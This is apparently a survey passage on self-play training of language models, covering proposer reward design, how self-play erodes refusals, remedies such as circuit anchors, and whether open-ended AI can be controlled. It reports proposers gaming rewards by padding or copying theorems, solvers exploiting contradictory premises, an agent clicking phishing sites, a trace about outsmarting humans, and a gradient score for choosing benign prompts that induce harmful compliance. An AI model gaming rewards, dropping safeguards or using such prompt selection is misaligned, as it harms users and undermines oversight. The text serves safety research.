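The proposer can also lose its reward as the solver trains. When Bailey and colleagues switched the solver to a different learning algorithm, its answers became so predictable that it solved most problems either on every attempt or on none. The proposer earns no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the system did no better than the same algorithm without a proposer.

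The paper's most striking claim is that, after 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version solved with four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which had trained on those same targets throughout and used about 1,900 generations per target, including the work on practice theorems. A comparison with RL alone is fairer. After four million generations, RL alone had never solved 1,346 of the targets. Self-guided self-play solved almost 10% of these after eight million generations. The extra computation may account for some of that, but self-guided self-play was making progress on them from the start.

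Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 targets to be solved. As the solver got closer to proving a target, more of the practice theorems written for that target became suitable for training. This would be expected if practice theorems serve as intermediate steps toward the target, but a solver that was getting better at everything could produce the same pattern.

### CompassPlay: rewarding the direction of an update

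*CompassPlay* (September 2026) rewards the proposer for tasks that would change the solver's parameters in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. It measures that direction with gradients. The loss for a solution is a number that falls as the model assigns that solution a higher probability, and its gradient lists how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly.

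Let $g$ be the gradient for a correct solution to the proposed task, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient for the solutions to some reference problems. If the solver took a small training step of size $\eta$ on the proposed task, the loss on the reference problems would fall by about

$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta)-L_{\text{ref}}(\theta-\eta g)\;\approx\;\eta\,\langle g,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$$

where $\langle g,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This product also grows with the sheer size of $g$, so the proposer's reward uses only the angle between the two gradients:

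$$r=\cos(g,g_{\text{ref}})=\frac{\langle g,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

Suppose a model had only two parameters and the reference gradient were (1, 0). A task with gradient (30, 40) has a dot product of 30 with the reference but a cosine of 0.6, because most of its effect is on the second parameter. A task with gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of only 2 but a cosine of 1, so it ranks below the first task by dot product and above it by cosine. In a single pair of coding runs, the cosine version finished 2 to 3 points ahead.

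The reward still applies only to tasks that the solver sometimes solves, so it is no better than a learnability reward at exposing mistakes that the solver makes every time.

The coding runs used 32 mathematics problems, hidden from the proposer, as the reference. In these runs, CompassPlay scored 2.7 points higher in mathematics than the learnability reward, but this gain is uncertain because CompassPlay's three runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. A full run also took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the learnability reward, because calculating gradients takes time. When both methods used 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by about 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

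The obvious next experiment would be to replace the reference with problems from another subject and check whether the solver improves there instead. *CompassPlay* compares several ways of calculating the gradients but doesn't report that test. The evidence that people can steer the curriculum by choosing a reference is therefore mostly the formula, plus a modest gain in roughly the expected area.

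A more direct method would be to train the solver on proposed tasks and see if it improves. An earlier system, SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on each group of tasks and rewards the proposer for the copy's gain on reference problems. *CompassPlay* reports that 20 steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours and left coding accuracy below its starting point. SOAR's code wasn't public, and the comparison relies on one run of a rebuilt version with several changes, so it is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how well it works.

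### When the proposer copies its reference

For Lean, *CompassPlay* used the 3,323 targets from self-guided self-play but showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved. The solver's proof served as the reference, so nobody had to supply one.

The proposer could easily earn this reward by repeating the theorem it was shown. The solver would then write much the same proof, so the two gradients would be nearly identical and the cosine would be close to 1. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies. In a check at iteration 39, 77.5% were identical to the original apart from the names of theorems and variables. Under the difficulty reward, near-copies had fallen below 1% by iteration 40.

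The remedy was to multiply the cosine by $1-J$, where $J$ is the fraction of distinct symbols and words that the two statements share. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and $J=0.9$ scores 0.095, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and $J=0.4$ scores 0.30. With this change, near-copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards.

With this correction, the solver had proved 2,031 targets after 150 iterations, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. *CompassPlay* emphasises that the solver reached 2,010 with 40% fewer GPU-hours under the corrected reward. Progress is slow by that stage, so even a small lead in theorems amounts to a large saving in GPU-hours. The 21-theorem difference is between single runs and could easily be luck.

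The cosine without the correction was ahead of the difficulty reward by an average of 3 targets during training. The novelty factor alone was behind by 8, and the two together were ahead by 14. This fits the idea that each part needs the other, though every version again had only one run.

A proposer can exploit the difficulty reward by padding theorems to make them needlessly hard, and it can exploit the cosine reward by copying, which adds nothing new. In both cases, researchers noticed the problem by examining the theorems and then added a rule against it.

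### Learning from the solver's own mistakes

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests the same idea outside Lean and without targets. Its system, DiagEvo, writes ordinary mathematics questions and uses majority votes as answer keys, as R-Zero does. It also keeps R-Zero's proposer reward, which is based on difficulty and repetition. DiagEvo directs the proposer through its prompts, which describe mistakes that the solver keeps making.

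After each round of training, a separate model compares an answer that disagrees with the majority with one that agrees, and describes the earliest difference in their reasoning. One question asked for the solutions of

$$\log_2(x-1)+\log_2(x-5)=3$$

The algebra gives $x=3\pm2\sqrt3$, but $x$ must be greater than 5, so only $3+2\sqrt3$ works. An answer that kept both solutions led to a note about failing to check the conditions after the algebra. The program counts how often each mistake recurs and uses the common ones in later prompts. The rest of the time, the proposer writes without restrictions.

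The solver later got a question about $\sqrt{x+6}=x$. In an early attempt it accepted both 3 and −2, but in a later one it checked them and rejected −2. When average agreement on questions about one kind of mistake reaches 70%, the system marks that mistake as mastered and stops targeting it.

On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 72.3% with the full system and 69.5% when the proposer wrote freely. Using only prompts about mistakes gave 70.1%, so a mixture worked best. The full system also peaked in the fifth round instead of the third, though it still declined afterwards. These gains support the view that difficulty alone doesn't capture what makes a task useful, in a setting where no one chose target problems.

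But the system counts any answer that disagrees with the majority as a mistake. If most of the solver's answers share an error, the system will treat the correct minority as mistaken and write more questions to train those answers away. It also judges mastery by agreement. When the proposer wrote freely, the majority answers were right for 83% of its questions after the first round and 65% after the fifth. On the same fifth-round questions, training with the record of mistakes raised this to 72%, and a stricter filter against close votes raised it to 75%.

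People also influenced the outcome less visibly, because Wei and colleagues used 600 labelled questions to tune the system and pick the best checkpoint. The model that diagnosed mistakes also came from outside.

### What the target list decides

A difficulty reward does not specify what the solver should get better at. In self-guided self-play, people specify this by choosing the 3,323 theorems and writing a rubric for useful practice. In CompassPlay's coding runs, they do it with 32 problems. The designer no longer writes the individual tasks but still has considerable influence over the task distribution $D$, through a list short enough for a person to read in full. That influence could be easy to overlook, because someone who inspected only CompassPlay's coding tasks and the solver's reward would find no sign of the mathematics problems that helped select those tasks.

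All of these experiments measure competence by counting theorems proved or questions answered. None tests the solver in situations where two possible goals would lead it to act differently. The proposers' padding and copying don't reveal misgeneralized goals either, because the training reward directly encouraged both. In Lean, a solver that looks for anything the compiler accepts usually looks the same as one that aims to do sound mathematics, since a proof that passes is a valid proof.

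If a faulty translation gives a theorem contradictory premises, such as $x$ being both greater than 3 and less than 2, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. A mathematician would report the error, but the solver earns the full reward for exploiting it and nothing for pointing it out. When Bailey and colleagues removed false theorems from their list, they told the model to count theorems with contradictory premises as solvable. The Guide's rubric penalises premises that a theorem doesn't need, but it has no rule against premises that contradict each other. A proposer could even earn a high reward for writing a contradiction that the solver finds only some of the time.

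## Safety behaviour measured after training on self-proposed tasks

While training the Absolute Zero Reasoner from Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues found reasoning that they named the "uh-oh moment". The model was planning a Python function whose output would be very hard to predict, and wrote that the aim was to outsmart groups of intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans".

Zhao and colleagues reported that the Llama version occasionally produced worrying reasoning, and suggested that such systems may need human oversight even when no human writes the tasks. They did not claim that the model had acquired a goal of outwitting people.

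A few such traces would be weak evidence for that claim anyway. Both the prompt and the reward push the proposer towards puzzles that the solver usually fails, so talk of outsmarting the reader nearly restates the assignment. A full run also produces 96,000 proposals, so if the untrained Llama model would write something like this once in 10,000, about ten examples would appear even if training had changed nothing. Testing whether training matters would require giving the same prompts to the untrained model and counting how often it writes such traces.

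Yu and colleagues argue in their self-play paper that a lack of supervision over reasoning steps could let unsafe patterns grow from one iteration to the next. This could happen even if no reward favours those patterns, because a whole response usually shares one reward. A sinister remark before a highly rewarded puzzle therefore becomes more likely along with the puzzle. The argument is hypothetical, however. If it is correct, such remarks should become more frequent during training, which a single trace can't show.

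### Refusals before and after training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared the released Absolute Zero models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to the same models before self-play. (This is not the group behind the spurious-reward experiments.) They gave the models harmful requests from four benchmarks. HarmBench has 400 requests, HEx-PHI 300, and SALAD-Bench more than 21,000. For these three, the table shows the percentage of responses that a judge model classified as safe. For RedCode-Gen, which has 160 requests for malicious software, it shows the percentage of requests that the model refused.

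| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell, though some of the drops would be weak evidence on their own. The ordinary 7B model's loss of 4.5 points on HarmBench could be partly chance, because a safe rate near 64% measured on 400 requests has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The SALAD-Bench drops are too large to be explained by chance, given the number of requests. On RedCode-Gen, the 7B Coder model went from refusing 50 requests to refusing one.

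It's less clear what the drops mean. These are base models, which normally haven't had the later training that teaches a model to refuse. On HEx-PHI, a judge rates each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and everything below 5 counts as safe, so a model can pass by answering a harmful request badly. Training that makes a model better at answering questions will therefore lower the share of responses counted as safe, even if the model never refused anything.

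RedCode-Gen avoids this problem because a useless program doesn't count as a refusal. But the test was run only on the Coder models, whose self-play consisted entirely of Python tasks, so they may simply have learned to respond to any request for code with code.

Shao and colleagues also tested AgentGen, which trains a model on environments and planning tasks that a language model generated. The starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, had already been through post-training, and its safety score also fell after training with AgentGen.

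To see when the decline happens, the group repeated Absolute Zero training on the two 7B models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. The smoothed curves slope downwards without a sudden drop. Shao and colleagues conclude that each step of self-improvement contributes to the decline. This is slightly more than a smoothed trend can establish.

They then gave the trained 7B model a short course of safety training, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-play. They describe this recovery as insufficient. However, the model gave 18 fewer safe responses to the 400 requests after self-play, and the safety training recovered 13 of them. The remaining difference of five is too small to show whether the recovery was incomplete.

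The behaviour of SEAgent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, is easier to interpret. A second model sets its practice tasks and makes them harder as the agent improves. After training, the agent completed an unsafe action in 55.3% of 140 test cases, up from 39.5%. The rate rose in eight of the ten scenarios, stayed at zero in one, and fell in the scenario about automated "are you human?" checks. The largest rise was on phishing websites, from 18.2% to 71.4%. The initial agent explicitly refused harmful instructions, but when a user wanted to hide a horrific picture in an ordinary video to startle viewers, the trained agent opened an image editor and started the task.

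### Anchoring the features behind refusal

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 steps with Absolute Zero, and separately with EVOL-RL. All three models reliably refused harmful requests at the start, so bad answers can't have inflated their starting scores. They refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests before training and about 70% to 75% afterwards, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. Under EVOL-RL, the refusal rate fell from 99.04% to 69.85% for Qwen, from 98.65% to 75.38% for Gemma, and from 96.22% to 72.13% for Llama.

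Their remedy is to find the parts of the model that produce refusals and discourage training from changing them. First, a tool called a transcoder translates the model's internal activity into a long list of features, most of which are inactive for any given input. Each feature then gets a score for its contribution to a refusal:

$$\alpha=\frac{\partial \log\pi(\text{refusal}\mid x)}{\partial f}\cdot f$$

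Here $f$ is how active the feature is on request $x$, and the fraction is how fast the log-probability of refusing rises with that activity. A feature with activity 2 and a rate of 0.3 scores 0.6. Liu and colleagues averaged each feature's scores over harmful requests and kept the features above a threshold. They did this for three collections, 1,429 requests in all, and defined the "safety circuit" as the features that passed in all three. It made up 1.2% to 1.8% of all features.

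Setting the circuit's activity to zero in the Llama model reduced refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%. Doing the same to randomly chosen features had no systematic effect.

During self-play, the anchor adds one term to each update:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,(g_{\text{evol}}-\lambda\,g_{\text{anchor}})$$

The first term, $g_{\text{evol}}$, is the direction that self-play would take on its own. The second, $g_{\text{anchor}}$, is the direction that would move the safety features away from their original behaviour, measured on 64 reference inputs. Subtracting $g_{\text{anchor}}$ moves the features back towards that behaviour. The designer sets $\lambda$, the strength of this correction, and $\eta$ is the step size.

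With the anchor, refusal rates stayed above 95% in all three models, and capability gains were about as large as without it. A safety reward, which penalized unsafe outputs during training, only partly stopped the decline and also reduced the gains. After a longer run of 5,000 steps, the Gemma model had a refusal rate of 95.81% and a capability score of 45.37 with the anchor, compared with 61.24% and 45.82 without it.

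These results are impressive, but the details need independent checking. Liu and colleagues give the anchor's strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The difference matters because the Llama model reached only about 90% refusals at 0.5. They also report exactly the same refusal rate, 69.85%, for two different models, Qwen3-4B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. At a strength of 0.8, they say only that the model refused fewer than 18% of harmless requests, and a rate close to that limit would make an assistant irritating to use.

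They also prove that if the anchor keeps the measured change in the safety features below $\epsilon$, the probability of refusing changes by at most $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. The proof treats refusal as depending mainly on the circuit, but the Llama model still refused nearly half of the harmful requests with its circuit switched off, so something else in the model was also producing refusals.

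The anchor lets designers control the model's behaviour without restricting the tasks the proposer writes or changing the task filter or the solver's reward. People decide what to protect by choosing the requests that identify the circuit, so the anchor protects only behaviour that someone thought to look for beforehand.

### Does it matter who wrote the tasks?

A before-and-after comparison shows that refusals declined during self-play, but it can't show that the self-written tasks caused the decline. Testing that would require training a second copy of the same model on human-written problems, for the same number of steps and with the same kind of reward. If its refusals fell just as far, the decline would be due to the training itself rather than to the model writing its own tasks.

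Earlier work gives good reasons to expect a decline in the second copy. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken refusals, and Yong and Bach found that harmless reasoning training can lead a model to produce reasoning that overrides its safety training. Shao and colleagues also report a safe rate of 52.25% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, compared with 63.5% after self-play. Self-play did less damage, but what this implies about human-written tasks depends on where the examples came from.

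EVOL-RL may already provide part of the control. Liu and colleagues describe its problems as self-generated, but its inventors presented it as a way to train without answer labels, which can be done with questions from an existing dataset. If Liu and colleagues ran it on existing questions, the similar declines under both methods would suggest that the source of the questions hardly matters.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, come closer to the missing experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers to mathematics problems supplied by the researchers. Refusals appeared to drop by 10 points in a first test with ten harmful requests, but the drop disappeared with 50 requests. Three repeats then gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, which shows that one test of one model can be misleading. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change is smaller than about 11 points.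 The HarmBench losses after Absolute Zero training, between 4.5 and 7.8 points, are within that range, so training on supplied problems might do as much damage as training on self-written ones, or none at all.

The reward gives another reason to suspect ordinary training. A model that answers every request and one that refuses only harmful requests behave identically on Python puzzles, so they earn the same reward. In the terms used for the cheese mazes, the training contains no distinguishing levels, so it can't favour the model that refuses harmful requests. It may slightly favour the model that answers everything, because mistakenly refusing a harmless puzzle incurs the penalty for bad formatting and no refusal earns a positive reward.

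All of this also applies to a human-written set of mathematics problems, but a designer who trains on a fixed dataset can address the problem more easily, by adding a few hundred harmful requests and rewarding refusals. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's proposer writes only Python tasks, so its designer would need a second source of tasks and a second verifier. Shao and colleagues count this limited control over the data among the features that distinguish self-evolving systems from ordinary fine-tuning.

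*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Agents became less safe even when they learned only from harmless experience, mainly because of experience carrying out tasks. Adding experience of refusing made them safer but also made them refuse too often.

### A model that trained on its own refusals

In one experiment, training a model on its own safe answers made it stop refusing harmful requests. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) had a model answer 20 harmful requests, all of which it initially refused or answered safely. GPT 5.6 Sol, not the model being trained, wrote the requests, so the tasks were not self-proposed. The experiment is still relevant because the training data came from the learner and looked harmless at the start.

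In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a request together with a short cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The student sees only the request and learns to assign the same probabilities to each next word as the teacher does:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,f)}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

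Here $x$ is the request, $f$ is the cue, and $y$ is an answer generated with the cue provided. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. After each update, the student becomes the next teacher and is given the cue again, so the cue's effect can compound.

The researchers then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions not used in training. With "Excellent" as the cue, the share of questions that the models answered instead of refusing rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. Their scores on grade-school mathematics and on following instructions didn't fall, so an ordinary capability test would not have shown the change. Safety deteriorated more in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones.

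Abdel Sadek and colleagues report these figures for the epoch of each training run that had the highest combined harm score on a separate set of questions, after excluding models that had begun to write nonsense. A developer who stopped training at a different epoch might see much less harm.

This study includes the controls that the self-play measurements need. When the researchers fine-tuned the original models on the same 20 safe answers, the models became slightly less compliant. When they kept the original model as the teacher throughout, compliance didn't rise either. A cue telling the model not to help had no harmful effect. The safe answers alone therefore didn't cause the damage, which required both a teacher that changed along with the student and a cue that didn't itself push towards refusing.

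Harmful requests weren't strictly necessary. Randomly chosen harmless prompts caused no misalignment, but specially selected ones did. To select them, the researchers defined a quantity $J(\theta)$, which rises as the model comes to prefer harmful answers over safe ones, and gave each harmless prompt $x$ the score

$$s(x)=\langle\nabla J(\theta),\,\Delta\theta(x)\rangle$$

where $\Delta\theta(x)$ is the change in the parameters that training on $x$ would cause. The score estimates how much that training would raise $J$. After training only on high-scoring prompts, Qwen3 14B complied with 83% of the SORRY-Bench questions. Its average harm score on a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, was only 24%, so many of the compliant answers were probably not very harmful.

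This is nearly the calculation that CompassPlay uses to reward its proposer, with harmful compliance in place of the reference mathematics problems. The choice among harmless-looking tasks can therefore affect safety in a way that a person reading the tasks wouldn't notice. Random prompts had no effect, so a proposer is unlikely to produce such tasks by chance. But a proposer's tasks are not random, and a learnability reward doesn't account for their effect on safety.

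A designer could also use the same score to filter tasks, by estimating how each proposed task would affect the model's refusals and rejecting the worst ones before training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest this as a first, loose safeguard. They developed the score for self-distillation, so it would need testing on self-play updates.

### Forgotten refusals or a new aim

In nearly all of these tests, a user asks for something harmful and a judge checks whether the model complies. A model that does worse has become more obedient, which is dangerous but is a different problem from having an aim of its own. If the Llama model had really acquired the aim of outsmarting people, it might be just as likely to ignore their requests.

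Most of the evidence suggests that training weakened the models' refusals rather than giving them new aims. Brief safety training restored most of the 7B model's lost safety performance on HarmBench. In the self-distillation experiments, the models changed most in the first few words of their answers, where a refusal usually begins. SEAgent clicked on phishing sites without being asked to, which looks more like lost caution than a weaker refusal, but losing caution doesn't require a new aim either.

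A further experiment by Shao and colleagues shows that refusals can fall without any training. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through human-written software problems from a standard benchmark and summarized the strategies that had helped. When the researchers put these notes into its prompt, its refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The model's parameters hadn't changed, so forgetting can't explain the drop. Telling the model to treat the notes only as a reference raised refusals to 66.9%. A change in context was enough to change how the model interpreted its task.

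The line between forgetting and learning a new goal is slightly blurred. Under Shah and colleagues' behavioural definition of a goal, a model that competently completes whatever anyone asks could count as having learned the goal "complete the request", which is the wrong goal only when a request is harmful. On that reading, the decline is a mild form of goal misgeneralization. But refusal scores alone don't establish this, because a model that had only forgotten to refuse would score the same.

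A test for the aim in the uh-oh moment would need a situation where outsmarting people and helping them call for different behaviour. For example, a researcher could ask the trained and untrained models for a puzzle that a nervous beginner should be able to solve. If the trained model kept writing puzzles far too hard for a beginner, even though it could write easy ones when a program graded them, that would be some evidence of a misplaced aim. An anchor on refusal features would not reveal or prevent such an aim, because the model could act on it without receiving a harmful request.

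### Self-play with safety in the reward

If refusals fade because training doesn't reward them, adding safety to the reward should allow self-play to strengthen them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) applies this idea. An attacker, acting as the proposer, rewrites requests to make them harder to handle safely, and the responding model learns to withstand the attacks. The curriculum consists of harmful requests, which are missing from Python self-play.

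Llama 3.1's earlier safety training unexpectedly made the attacker refuse to rewrite some requests, which reduced the supply of attacks for the later safety training. In one run, the refusals began at around step 200. Over a sample of several thousand attacks, the attacker that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 25.27% of the time, compared with 7.21% when training started from a version of the model with its refusals deliberately weakened. Qwen models didn't show the problem.

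## The dispute over whether open-ended AI can be controlled

Self-play on coding puzzles still leaves people to design most of the model. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes leaving nearly all of the design to an "AI-generating algorithm", which would start from simple components and learn to produce general AI, roughly AI at least as smart as a human. Clune had also worked on POET, and his proposal takes the idea of a learner that chooses its own tasks about as far as it can go. Researchers disagree about how much control anyone would have over such a system.

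### Clune's three pillars

Clune contrasts his proposal with what he calls the manual path, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and somebody eventually assembles dozens or hundreds of them into a working machine. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn three things, which he calls pillars:

1. the architecture of the network, meaning how its parts connect;
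2. the learning algorithm, so that an outer training process produces agents that are good at learning new tasks;
3. the environments in which the agents learn, including the reward in each environment.

POET was an early step towards the third pillar, which Clune considers the hardest and least studied. In the notation for ordinary RLVR, this pillar covers the task distribution $D$ and the reward $r$, while the other two cover the model and the rule that updates it. People would still supply some ingredients, such as the kinds of artificial neuron and the format for describing an environment. They would also have to decide what to reward the environment generator for.

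Clune bases part of his case on the history of computer vision. Programmers first tried to write vision systems by hand. Later they designed the visual features and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012, they got better results from networks that learned everything. Clune expects learned designs to replace hand-designed learning systems in the same way. He also argues that this is the only approach we can be certain works, because biological evolution produced the human mind from very simple beginnings.

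Evolution shows that such a process can work with a whole planet and billions of years, but Clune treats it as an open question whether a version practical for us to run would work. He thought his path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but he was very uncertain. Later language-model systems are a hybrid. They generate their own tasks, but people designed their architectures and learning algorithms, and the models learned from human text before any self-play began.

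Clune would rather have an algorithm that keeps inventing and solving new environments than have the environment generator aim directly at intelligence. He expects that general AI will eventually be among the solutions. Borrowing an example from Stanley and Lehman, he argues that nobody could get from bacteria to human-level intelligence by selecting the bacteria that do best on IQ tests, because all the bacteria would score the same.

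His most promising idea is to reward the generator when agents from earlier environments learn faster in the new one than agents that start from scratch, and still have something to learn there. This would discourage challenges that are hard in arbitrary ways. But like a learnability reward, this reward doesn't depend on which goals the agents acquire.

Clune considers his path more dangerous than the manual one. A researcher might combine the right ingredients without realizing it and start a runaway process, although he thought this unlikely any time soon. The resulting AI would probably be harder to understand than one people built piece by piece, and its values would be less likely to match ours. He worries in particular about copying the competitive side of evolution, since violence and deception might help agents survive in a competitive simulated world. If such worlds were the fastest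 route to general AI, some organizations would have a reason to use them anyway. The simulated agents might also suffer, as animals did during evolution. Clune published the proposal partly because he found it hard to imagine society leaving the fastest path to AI unexplored, and he wanted people to be able to prepare.

### A definition based on surprise

We need to know which systems count as open-ended before we can say whether they are controllable. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or trained agents. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer predicts a later artifact, the $T$-th, and the loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong the prediction is.

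The system is novel if, however much the observer has seen, there is always an artifact further ahead that is harder to predict:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always improves the prediction of what is still to come:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

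Here $\forall$ means "for every", $\exists$ means "there is", and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer.

Pure static on a television isn't novel to an observer who has learned what static is like, because there is nothing more to learn. If the television keeps switching to unrelated channels, what it shows isn't learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The papers from a good research lab could be both novel and learnable, since each may surprise a student and still make more sense to one who has read the earlier papers.

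For an example in numbers, imagine a counter on an endless row of squares. Every day someone tosses a coin and moves the counter one square to the right for heads or one to the left for tails. The best guess for any later day is the counter's current square, and the expected squared error of that guess is the number of days in between:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]=T-t$$

On day 10, the expected error is 10 for day 20 and 20 for day 30. By day 20, the expected error for day 30 has fallen to 10. Both conditions hold, so the counter is open-ended under the definition, even though it would soon bore an observer. Hughes and colleagues might answer that a bored observer should use a different loss, since in their definition the loss expresses what the observer finds interesting. That seems fair, but it means the two conditions alone don't make a system creative. Neither depends on whether the artifacts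 are useful or safe.

The argument that open-endedness is essential starts from the definition of a superhuman AI as one that would do a wide range of tasks better than any human. Humans acquire new knowledge through open-ended invention, so the AI would have to be capable of it too. Hughes and colleagues add that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't stay novel forever to an observer who can model the same data. If making discoveries is one of the tasks, the need for open-endedness follows almost immediately. However, the argument concerns what a superhuman AI would produce, and leaves open whether the AI would have to write its own training tasks to get there.

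Hughes and colleagues' examples of open-ended systems include POET and AlphaGo, which became superhuman at Go partly by playing against itself. Another is AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended only over that period. By the same standard, R-Zero was open-ended for a few iterations at most, because its later questions were mostly duplicates.

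Hughes and colleagues think that open-ended systems will be hard to guide, because they often have no clear objective to adjust and are unpredictable by design. But the definition gives designers a reason to keep such systems understandable. Once the artifacts become too complex for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for human observers. The definition doesn't prevent this from happening, since a system can keep running after people stop understanding it.

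Novelty doesn't guarantee thorough exploration either. Other researchers found that reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, can lose to strategies simple enough for amateur players to learn.

### What evolution suggests about control

Clune returned to the subject in 2020 with Ecoffet and Lehman. Ecoffet and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. The explicit incentive in open-ended search is only a guess about what will lead to creativity, so it sits further from the ideal objective than in ordinary training.
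2. Small changes in such a system can have large and distant effects, which makes it hard to work out in advance what a different incentive would produce.
3. Agents that can learn may also develop incentives of their own, as humans did in the course of evolution. People enjoy sex, for example, but use birth control.
4. This further departure may be a good thing. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, and they have used it to question their desires and to pursue things like justice. A society that cared only about maximizing reproduction would discard these as inefficient.
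5. A designer who hopes for something similar from open-ended AI may therefore not want the agents to stick to the explicit incentive, whereas much work on AI safety tries to make them do exactly that.

The final step in Ecoffet and colleagues' argument is hard to reconcile with the orthogonality thesis, which they say has relatively strong philosophical support. If the thesis is right, a superintelligent AI could devote itself to making paperclips while fully understanding how trivial this is. Safety researchers usually infer that the AI's objective must fully reflect human interests, because a powerful optimizer could do enormous damage with a slightly wrong one. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that this reasoning assumes an agent tightly bound to one objective, and that humans seem able to rise above their inborn desires, at least to some degree.

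But the thesis also counts against relying on agents to rise above their incentives. If high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, agents that abandon the incentive they evolved under could pursue almost anything, including making paperclips. Ecoffet and colleagues note that moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively true, would make capable agents more likely to reach the same moral judgments as people. Philosophers dispute moral realism, and even if it is true, an agent might recognize a moral truth without caring about it.

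People approve of what humans became, but they judge by values that evolution gave them. Someone who had set up evolution to produce as many descendants as possible would regard birth control as a failure.

The analogy also fits some systems better than others. Humans keep learning throughout their lives, which gives them a chance to question what they want, while a POET walker's weights stay fixed during an attempt at a course. There is also only one history of life to study, and Ecoffet and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive on whether a second run would turn out similarly.

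Cases where people have intervened in evolution are more informative. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, and made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production produced "killer bees", and the cane toads that people released in Australia caused ecological havoc without affecting the problem they were meant to solve. The outcomes plausibly differed because the fox breeders chose the parents in every generation, while nobody chose which toads bred once they were loose. If this carries over to AI, designers would keep more control by selecting tasks and agents throughout a run than by choosing good starting conditions and leaving the system alone.

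Ecoffet and colleagues suggest experiments that would help show whether open-ended AI can be controlled. One is to copy a search partway through, continue the copies with different random seeds, and measure how far they drift apart. Another is to have a search discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is harder than filtering out bad results afterwards, because the search has to avoid bad behaviours without first trying them.

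### When a safety test stops being valid

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a single safety test can't be enough for an open-ended system. They adopt the definition by Hughes and colleagues and add an estimate of harm. Let $R_t(A_{t'})$ be the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from a later artifact $A_{t'}$, and let $\epsilon$ be the most that people will accept. Certification fails if

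$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon$$

So a certificate may cover the artifacts that come soon but not later ones. Sheth and colleagues give a similar formula for how well the artifacts match human values.

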